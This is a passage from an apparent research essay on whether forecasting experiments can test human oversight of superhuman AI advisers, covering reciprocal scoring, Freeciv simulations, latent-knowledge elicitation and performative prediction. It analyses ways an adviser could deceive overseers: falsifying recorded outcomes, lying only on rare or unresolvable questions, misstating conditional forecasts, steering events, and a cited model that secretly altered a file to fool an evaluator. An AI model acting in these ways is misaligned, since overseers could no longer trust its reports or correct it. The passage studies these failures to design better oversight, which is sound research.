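The incentive fails when someone knows something that the other team doesn't. Suppose a forecaster finds an untranslated speech that raises their estimate of a rate cut from 65% to 85%. If they expect the other team to miss it, they should still answer 65%. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss things. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the speech, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But the person who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median, and the calculation doesn't apply to insights that only one forecaster could have.

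Laziness is another problem, because forecasters all get full pay if they give the same careless answer. The paper's solution is to include at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious, so that anyone who wants to match that person's answer has to do the work.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten figures for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. The main measure was the error in people's central estimates, expressed in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower scores are better. The median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the third group. Chance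 could easily explain the difference between the first two groups.

On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the scores were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32. The accuracy group's lead over the matching group was statistically significant here (p = 0.03), and paying for agreement improved scores only about two-thirds as much as paying for accuracy did. All these comparisons depend on just ten outcomes.

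The experiment didn't test the most doubtful part of the method, which is whether two groups would stay accurate if neither was scored against outcomes. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so participants were trying to match people who had a reason to be right. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted forecast stands in for the outcome, than to scoring two teams only against each other. The result supports using a reliable panel if one exists.

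Proxy scoring removes luck from the score. In the earlier example of overseers who say 70% and 60%, chance hides the better one's advantage on any single question. Scored against a panel that says 70%, they get exactly 0 and 0.01. *the forecasting proficiency test*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, therefore recommends such measures for finding good forecasters quickly, since the original superforecasters needed nine months to prove themselves.

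But if the panel gives 60%, the worse overseer gets the perfect score. Adding questions on which the panel makes the same mistake only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

This risk is greater when all the judges are copies of one AI model. Let two judges' forecasts each have an average squared error of $v$, measured from the true probability, and let the errors be unbiased with a correlation of $\rho$. The average squared distance between their forecasts is

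$$2v(1-\rho).$$

With $v = 0.02$ and a correlation of 0.3, which might describe two people with different sources, the distance is 0.028. With a correlation of 0.9, which might describe two copies of a model, it is 0.004. The copies appear to agree seven times as closely, although they are no more accurate. No published study appears to have measured this effect in reciprocal scoring, but Bosse and colleagues found that identically prompted copies of their resolver disagreed less often than differently prompted ones. Keeping teams anonymous makes it harder for people to collude, but it wouldn't help much with copies, which can arrive at the same convenient answer without communicating.

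Reciprocal scoring may still be worth trying when the outcome will never be known. Karger, Monrad and colleagues used it to estimate how 13 American policies or combinations of policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, including some that the government never adopted. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range questions, where the alternative is often to pay forecasters without checking their work.

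### Predicting what a researcher will conclude

If one person is more trustworthy than the available crowd, forecasters can predict what that person would conclude after investigating the question. This also works for questions that no event will settle, such as whether pre-industrial Britain's laws favoured industrialisation more than those of continental Europe.

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 trial of this idea. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. She spent three minutes on each and made an initial estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would think of each claim after about 45 minutes of research. She investigated eight of the ten, drawn at random. As in the replication markets, the random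 draw gave forecasters a reason to take care over every claim.

The average forecast of 19 people, recruited mostly through forecasting and effective altruism circles, predicted her conclusions well. Its logarithmic score was about what a forecaster would get for giving a 70% chance to something that then happened. Her own first estimates and those of a second group, recruited from an online platform for paid tasks, scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance.

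The size of the improvement is hard to interpret. The authors suggest that much of it may have come from averaging, which widened an overly narrow range of estimates. Van Nostrand also read the sources and models the forecasters had collected, with their opinions removed, before she reached her conclusions, so the forecasters influenced the answer they were trying to predict. The method also didn't save money at this scale. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, estimates that money spent on the forecasters produced a little over 70% as much value as money spent on her. AI forecasters would be much cheaper, and they could forecast hundreds of claims while she evaluated only a few.

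The main objection is that forecasters learn to predict the evaluator's judgment instead of the truth. If a forecaster knows that a claim is false but expects Van Nostrand to rate it 80% likely, the forecaster earns the most by answering 80%. Random selection makes people honest only about what they expect her to conclude. The second group of forecasters may have done worse partly because they didn't know who the evaluator was, though they also had less time and used simpler forecasts. An AI adviser that knew an evaluator's blind spots would have the same incentive to reproduce them. If it expected a reviewer to miss the shared flaw in ten safety papers, it would predict approval.

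Van Nostrand tested her own reliability by spending three more hours on two of the claims and rating the others again a week later. Her answers hardly changed. This suggests that she judged consistently, but the test can't detect a mistake she would make both times.

The organisers suggest asking forecasters what they believe themselves, as well as what they predict the evaluator will conclude. Someone who predicts her accurately and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. Nobody can score the forecasters' own beliefs, though, so they have less reason to report them carefully. An experimenter could send the claims with the largest disagreements to a second evaluator who has more time.

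### Replaying a simulated world

A simulation lets experimenters check forecasts against outcomes without the wait, but only for invented events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark built on Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players run the game to turn 60, and forecasters receive a report of about 300 lines with tables, histories and maps. They then predict the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. A typical question is whether one civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

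Every forecaster sees the same evidence, and none can search the web for the answer. Nine leading models used the reports to answer questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, but their average Brier scores on questions about the future ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Some would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 games, and the collapse of one empire can decide many of them.

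The greatest advantage of games over real events is that experimenters can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again. They can then check forecasts of what happens both with and without the change, which is never possible in real life. In what they present as a demonstration, Lee and colleagues switched a Freeciv civilization's government to a republic, or gave it 500 gold, and played on. All nine models forecast the altered world better when told about the change. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, however, adding the switch to a republic to the question worsened the model's Brier score from 0.169 to 0.360, which is hard to reconcile with those gains.

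One altered game doesn't measure a causal effect either, because the two versions may also differ by luck. Suppose a republic raises the chance of reaching 25 cities from 50% to 60%. An experimenter would need to play each version about 385 times to detect the difference with the usual 80% power. Lee and colleagues propose replaying games many times as a next step. Replays would also give a close estimate of the true probability, which no real event can provide. A thousand replays would measure a 70% chance to within about three percentage points, and experimenters could then score forecasts against that figure with almost no influence from luck.

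The Freeciv questions have already exposed a weakness in AI forecasters. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. At 30 turns ahead, more capable models gave better ranges, with a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. They detected rapid growth and extrapolated it, so their highest estimates were far too high when the growth stopped.

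Yes-or-no questions about the same games hid this problem, and the more capable models did better on them. A forecaster who expects a treasury to hold 1,000 gold and one who expects 100,000 will both be confident that it will exceed 500, so they get similar Brier scores whatever happens.

Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. This is good evidence that a simulation can reveal faults that matter in real forecasts. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still extrapolated the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high. An overseer who read that reasoning could have asked why the estimate did not allow for a reform.

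Other abilities may not carry over from Freeciv to the real world. At 30 turns, models' rankings in Freeciv had a correlation of 0.63 with their rankings on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions, but at 150 turns the correlation was only 0.17. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules and don't adapt as people do. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another Freeciv benchmark, warns that a good score doesn't validate policy advice for human societies.

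An oversight experiment could also use Freeciv, with advisers debating a saved game before an overseer. Human overseers would need training first. In a pilot with ten people and 24 questions, the group's average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over every answer. An overseer who knows so little about the game might improve just by deferring to an adviser.

The four methods detect different errors:

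| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Forecasts that contradict each other | A false but coherent view of the future |
| Reciprocal scoring | Careless forecasts and errors that other judges don't share | Errors that all the judges share, and correct insights that only one of them has |
| Predicting a later evaluation | Forecasts that a trusted researcher would reject after investigating | The researcher's own mistakes |
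| Simulated worlds | Poor calibration, unrealistic ranges and wrong beliefs about cause and effect within the simulation | Errors that arise only with real people and events |

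## How closely does forecasting match the supervision of superhuman judgment?

An overseer who forecasts an interest-rate decision with an AI adviser is in much the same position as someone supervising a system that outperforms every expert. The adviser may know more than the overseer and anyone the overseer could ask. If it gives a probability of 80%, nobody, including the experimenters, can tell yet whether that is sensible, but the overseer must still decide how far to trust it.

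Forecasting resembles the supervision of superhuman judgment more closely than it did in 2024, because the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. Researchers can score forecasts against outcomes, which don't depend on what experts know, so forecasting is one of the few areas in which they can measure how people handle advice at or above the best human level. But forecasts differ from superhuman work in ways that could make an oversight method look safer than it is.

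### Chance and depth

Forecasts are hard mainly because of things that nobody can know yet. Superhuman work may be hard because the reasoning is too long or too unfamiliar for a person to follow, even if the evidence already settles the answer. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse it. Refusing everything inscrutable would permanently rule out a large share of what the AI could do.

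Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish evaluators who can't see everything an AI system did from those who see all of it but can't judge it, as might happen with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Giving everyone the same file of evidence deals with the first problem. The second hardly arises in the interest-rate example, because an economist can follow any argument for a cut that fits on a few pages.

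Experimenters could study depth separately by comparing questions that have the same irreducible uncertainty but need different amounts of analysis. For example, the overseer might have to forecast whether one ball drawn from a bag of 100 will be red, when either 80 or 20 of the balls are red. In the easy version, the evidence file states how many balls are red. In the hard version, the number follows from a 40-page calculation that the adviser can do and the overseer can't.

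Chance contributes $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ to the expected Brier score in both versions. An overseer with the easy file can reach that score alone. An overseer with the hard file who answers 50% scores 0.25, and the extra 0.09 is due entirely to the depth of the calculation. Suppose two advisers then debate the hard file, one arguing for 80 red balls and the other for 20. If the overseer believes the right adviser 90% of the time and always adopts the figure of the adviser it believes, the expected score is about 0.20. Experimenters could lengthen the calculation to find the point at which debate stops helping.

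Small machine-learning experiments offer a more realistic version. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted each changed program's score. Forecasts from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for 49% of the variation in the scores.

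Much of the remaining 51% probably isn't due to chance. In a separate set of ideas, two models each wrote code for the same idea, and the results nearly matched in 58 of 66 cases. Rerunning the same code with different random starting points would measure chance more directly. Longer reasoning also helped the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts accounted for 28% of the variation at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. An experimenter could therefore sort questions by how much a strong model improves when it reasons for longer from the same evidence. The experimenter could then check whether overseers benefit as much from advice on the questions where longer reasoning helps most.

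The objection applies to most of the forecasting questions researchers have used. But better questions can avoid it, so it isn't a reason to stop using delayed outcomes.

### Questions that never resolve

If outcomes become known, a developer can train a model on them directly, as *Future-as-Label* did, and may not need an oversight method. Oversight matters most when the developer can't do this. For example, an AI adviser may explain why inflation fell last year, but no event will ever show whether the explanation is right. It may predict that a nuclear waste store will stay sealed for 300 years, but the outcome will come too late for the people who must approve the design. Or it may judge a new AI model safe to release, but the developer will find out whether that was right only after a release that can't be undone.

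Questions that resolve can still be useful tests. A forecasting experiment withholds the outcome from overseers until the end, just as a sandwiching experiment withholds the experts' judgment. If overseers judge well before outcomes are known, they may also judge well on questions that never resolve.

That inference assumes the adviser behaves the same way on both kinds of question. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it might not. The paper imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so the video still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense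 have worked out that the tampering will happen, but a person watching the video can't tell.

The developers could train another part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using examples simple enough for people to be certain of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter that could pass this training. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out into plain language, while the human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree on every training example that people have labelled correctly, but disagree once the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If people label even one training example wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better.

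Predicting the camera's future video is like forecasting, because anyone can later compare the prediction with the video itself. The diamond's location can be checked only through what the sensors record. Similarly, an adviser could have an excellent record on rate decisions and still answer unresolvable questions by guessing what the overseer will find convincing. No number of resolved questions would expose this. Selecting questions at random to check, as in the replication markets, would help only if someone could check any question selected.

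Researchers have had some success in extracting information that a model has but doesn't report. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use certain information, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they had it. An AI auditor then tried to work out the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model finish it.

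Both teams had planted the error or the secret themselves, so they knew what to look for. They couldn't plant knowledge that only a superhuman system has. Forecasts would allow a harder test, because researchers wouldn't know the answers when they ran it. They could train an adviser to misreport its forecasts on unresolved questions, use a probe to recover its actual forecasts, and wait to see whether the recovered forecasts are more accurate than the reported ones.

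Forecasting questions have outcomes that superhuman work lacks, and this difference limits the conclusions from forecasting tests more than any other. Overseers who can't supervise an adviser on questions that resolve are unlikely to do better on questions that don't. A failed test is therefore good evidence against an oversight method, but a pass is much weaker evidence for it.

### When the record can't be trusted

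The announcement itself settles a forecast that the European Central Bank will announce a rate cut. Most records are less direct. An unemployment rate comes from a survey, and a company's sales figures are little evidence of whether its software is becoming impossible to maintain. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand sometimes earned the reward by moving in front of the ball, which looked like grasping on video.

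A capable system might also falsify the record on purpose. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this. One contains short computer programs that protect or steal a diamond in a simulated vault, along with three measurements meant to show whether the diamond is still there. In one example, the program removes the diamond, leaves a rock of the same hardness, and rewrites the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. All three measurements then read as if the diamond were still there.

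In the difficult part of the training data, the diamond was present and all three measurements were positive in 40% of cases. In another 10%, all three were positive but the diamond was gone, so anyone who trusted three positive measurements would have been wrong one time in five. The detection methods that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance. The researchers built the discrepancies into the data themselves, so the work doesn't show how well the methods would catch a system trying to avoid detection.

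An adviser in an experiment is unlikely to influence a central bank's decision, but it might be able to falsify the recorded outcome. AI agents that search the web now resolve many forecasting questions, so an adviser able to publish web pages would only have to fool the agent. If an adviser is right on 80% of questions and can falsify the record on a quarter of the rest, its recorded accuracy rises to 85%. Overseers who correctly rejected its advice on the falsified questions would lose points and those who believed it would gain them, so the test would favour a method that made people more gullible.

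Experimenters can prevent tampering by confining the adviser to the conversation and resolving questions from official sources that many other people watch. With those precautions, tampering is a minor objection to tests that use public events, but a stronger one to applying their results elsewhere. When AI agents run a safety experiment and also write up the results, the overseer has to judge whether the record is genuine, and forecasting elections or interest rates gives no practice at that.

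### Forecasts that change what happens

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability of $p$, the real chance of a run becomes

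$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes itself exactly right. The expected Brier score is $(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)(1-f(p))$, which gives these results (lower is better):

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a bank run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

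The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one almost certain. A forecast of 10% would have been exactly right, and the bank would probably have survived. Lower Brier scores are better, and more predictable events produce lower scores, so a forecaster that can influence events can gain by making them more predictable, even if its forecasts become somewhat less accurate.

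Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way, even when only one honest forecast exists. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules that make the highest-scoring answer as close to honest as desired. They also prove that this is impossible for forecasts over three or more outcomes. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) likewise finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids the problem within its model.

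Sometimes no honest forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many COVID-19 cases above 50%. If distancing always works and cases always surge without it, any forecast above 50% prevents the surge and any other forecast allows it. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one for a world with distancing and one for a world without it. But Boeken and colleagues show that even then, the usual scoring rules don't guarantee honest answers.

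An oversight experiment can keep its forecasts from affecting outcomes by sealing them until the questions resolve, so that a central bank, for example, can't react to them. Training on past events also avoids the problem, since a forecast can't change what has already happened. *Future-as-Label* notes, however, that it didn't evaluate feedback loops in deployed use.

Sealing forecasts makes the experiment fair but less like real supervision. Developers ask for advice in order to act on it, so a deployed adviser will nearly always have some influence over the events it predicts. A sealed test can establish that an adviser is honest when it has no such influence. Testing what the adviser does when it can gain from steering events would require an experiment in which somebody acts on its advice.

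### Right answers for bad reasons

An adviser might misread the inflation figures, predict a rate cut, and turn out to be right because the bank was worried about something else. It would get the same score as if it had understood the situation.

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, tried to grade reasoning separately. They gave AI models past questions and only the evidence available at an earlier date, then scored whether the answer was right, whether the sources the model cited were relevant, and whether the model had identified the events that later proved important. For the last measure, an AI system studied each question after it resolved and drew a dated diagram of the events that led to the outcome.

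The models were right 68.8% of the time on average with a search tool and 58.7% from memory alone. When they also had to draw their own diagram of causes, accuracy was 64.4%, and the diagrams contained only 9.8% of the five most important events per question. Right answers tended to come with better diagrams and more relevant sources than wrong ones, so the reasoning was related to accuracy. Still, the models were often right without identifying most of the supposedly important events.

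The 9.8% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The reference diagrams covered everything up to the resolution date, so a model could get full marks only by predicting events that hadn't happened yet and dating them to within a week. Chi and colleagues had people check the events but describe the causal links as approximate. A forecaster can also reason well from the available evidence and still not foresee the event that decides the outcome.

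Over hundreds of questions, bad reasoning should usually produce bad scores, but it can still score well if it relies on a pattern that happens to hold throughout the test. An adviser that assumes the European bank always follows the American one will do well until the two diverge. A good score is therefore enough reason to trust an adviser on more questions of the same kind in similar conditions. An overseer who wants to rely on the adviser for something new has to judge its reasons, and the score offers little help with that. Good Judgment says the leaders it advises also need rationales and a full range of possibilities, although the company sells both.

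### An adviser with nothing to gain by lying

Developers reward ordinary forecasting systems for accuracy, so these systems have no obvious incentive to mislead anyone, but a model trained on human approval may have one. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which such models misled people with limited time or skill into overrating the models' answers and programs. They also cite an experiment in which a language model secretly altered a file and convinced an automated evaluator that the model had completed a checklist.

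Assigning the adviser a side by coin toss gives it a reason to mislead about half the time, and overseers who can't resist such an adviser are unlikely to resist a more determined one. But an assigned adviser can't choose which questions to mislead on. Suppose another adviser can, and is honest on 99 questions out of 100. On the remaining question, the best estimate is 70%, and the adviser persuades the overseer to say 30%. The overseer's expected Brier score worsens by 0.16 on that question, but by only 0.0016 when averaged over all the questions. An experiment with the usual 80% power would need about 4,900 questions to detect that difference. If the adviser lied only on questions that never resolve, no experiment of this kind would detect it.

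Researchers could better approximate the real danger by training an adviser to win overseers' approval, then measuring on unresolved questions how far its arguments depart from its private forecasts. Bansal and colleagues tested for a related bias and found that models were no more optimistic about their own machine-learning ideas than about other models' ideas, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations. This is only mildly reassuring, since the models had nothing to gain by promoting their own work. Forecasting can be a fair test of whether people resist misleading arguments if experimenters give the adviser a motive to mislead, but it is poorly suited to testing for rare, deliberate deception.

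### What would have happened otherwise

Decision-makers usually want to know what their choice will cause. A conditional forecast, such as the chance that unemployment will rise if the central bank cuts rates, can badly mislead them about this. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. The bank cuts rates 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong.

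| Economy | Chance that unemployment rises after a cut | Chance without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 70% |
| Strong | 10% | 20% |

A cut makes a rise in unemployment ten percentage points less likely, whether the economy is weak or strong. But most cuts come when the economy is weak, so the chance that unemployment rises is 50% given a cut and only 30% given no cut. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but an overseer who used them to measure the cut's effect would wrongly conclude that it does harm.

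Conditional questions also give the adviser a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer will adopt whichever of two safety measures the adviser rates more likely to succeed. The adviser believes that measure A has a 60% chance and measure B a 10% chance. If it reports these beliefs honestly, the developer chooses A, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it says instead that A has only a 5% chance, the developer chooses B. The false forecast for A is then never tested, and the adviser's expected score improves to 0.09.

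Boeken and colleagues show that in some decisions of this kind, the right rewards can make honesty the best strategy. One example combines an ordinary accuracy score with a reward for how well the decision turns out. Another remedy is to choose at random occasionally, so that every option has some chance of being tested, but nobody would accept that for a choice that could be catastrophic.

The evidence on how well AI systems answer such questions is recent and mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute found them weaker on conditional questions, but Bansal and colleagues tested causal forecasting more directly by running the program with and without each change. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. Some of this success may have come from recognising bad changes, since the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program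 worse. The model was also too cautious, typically predicting a move of about 1.2 standard deviations when a change moved the result by two.

Accuracy varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 94% of the variation on one task and 39% on another, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81% to 2%. Bansal and colleagues found that models underestimated effects in machine learning, but they also note that earlier research found language models overestimating effects in social science experiments. A correction that works in one field could therefore make forecasts worse in another.

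*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts of what happens when someone changes conditions in a simulation of a real system. Leading language models scored best overall, but every method tested did much worse on novel scenarios. Scores on those scenarios fell further as more conditions changed at once. Decisions about unfamiliar technology are likely to involve many such changes.

Outside a laboratory or a simulation, the correct answer to a causal question is itself an estimate. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asks language models and 12 people to predict how five policies affected the crowdsourced fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers fitted a statistical model to data from before each policy and used it to estimate what would have happened without the policy. They called a difference of up to 20% from that estimate "stable", a threshold they chose after seeing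 how it divided the answers. A forecaster whose prediction is more accurate than the statistical estimate may be marked wrong, as can happen with other answer keys.

Delayed outcomes are a good test of causal advice when people can try both the advised action and the alternative, as in a randomised trial, a machine-learning experiment or a replayed game of Freeciv. But they can't show what would have happened if people had chosen differently in a one-off decision, and many of the most important decisions about AI are like this.

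### Four kinds of question compared

The ratings below apply to the questions as researchers have mostly used them. An experimenter can give the adviser an incentive to mislead on any of these questions by assigning a side to argue.

| | Unknown to everyone when judged? | Is the model above human level? | Incentive to mislead | Depth of reasoning | Speed of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World forecasts | Yes | About level with the best people | Low | Usually modest, since much of the work is finding evidence | Days to decades |
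| Replications | Yes, if nobody has seen the new data | Not established | Low for the AI system, though a paper's authors want to persuade | Moderate, mainly methods and statistics | Usually months or longer |
| Experiments not yet run | Yes | Probably in some fields | Low in tests so far, but higher if a model gains from having its own ideas approved | Potentially high | Quick for small computer experiments, slow for most laboratory work |
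| Questions with expert answers | No | Above the overseer but below the experts | Low | High if the experimenter chooses hard problems | Immediate |
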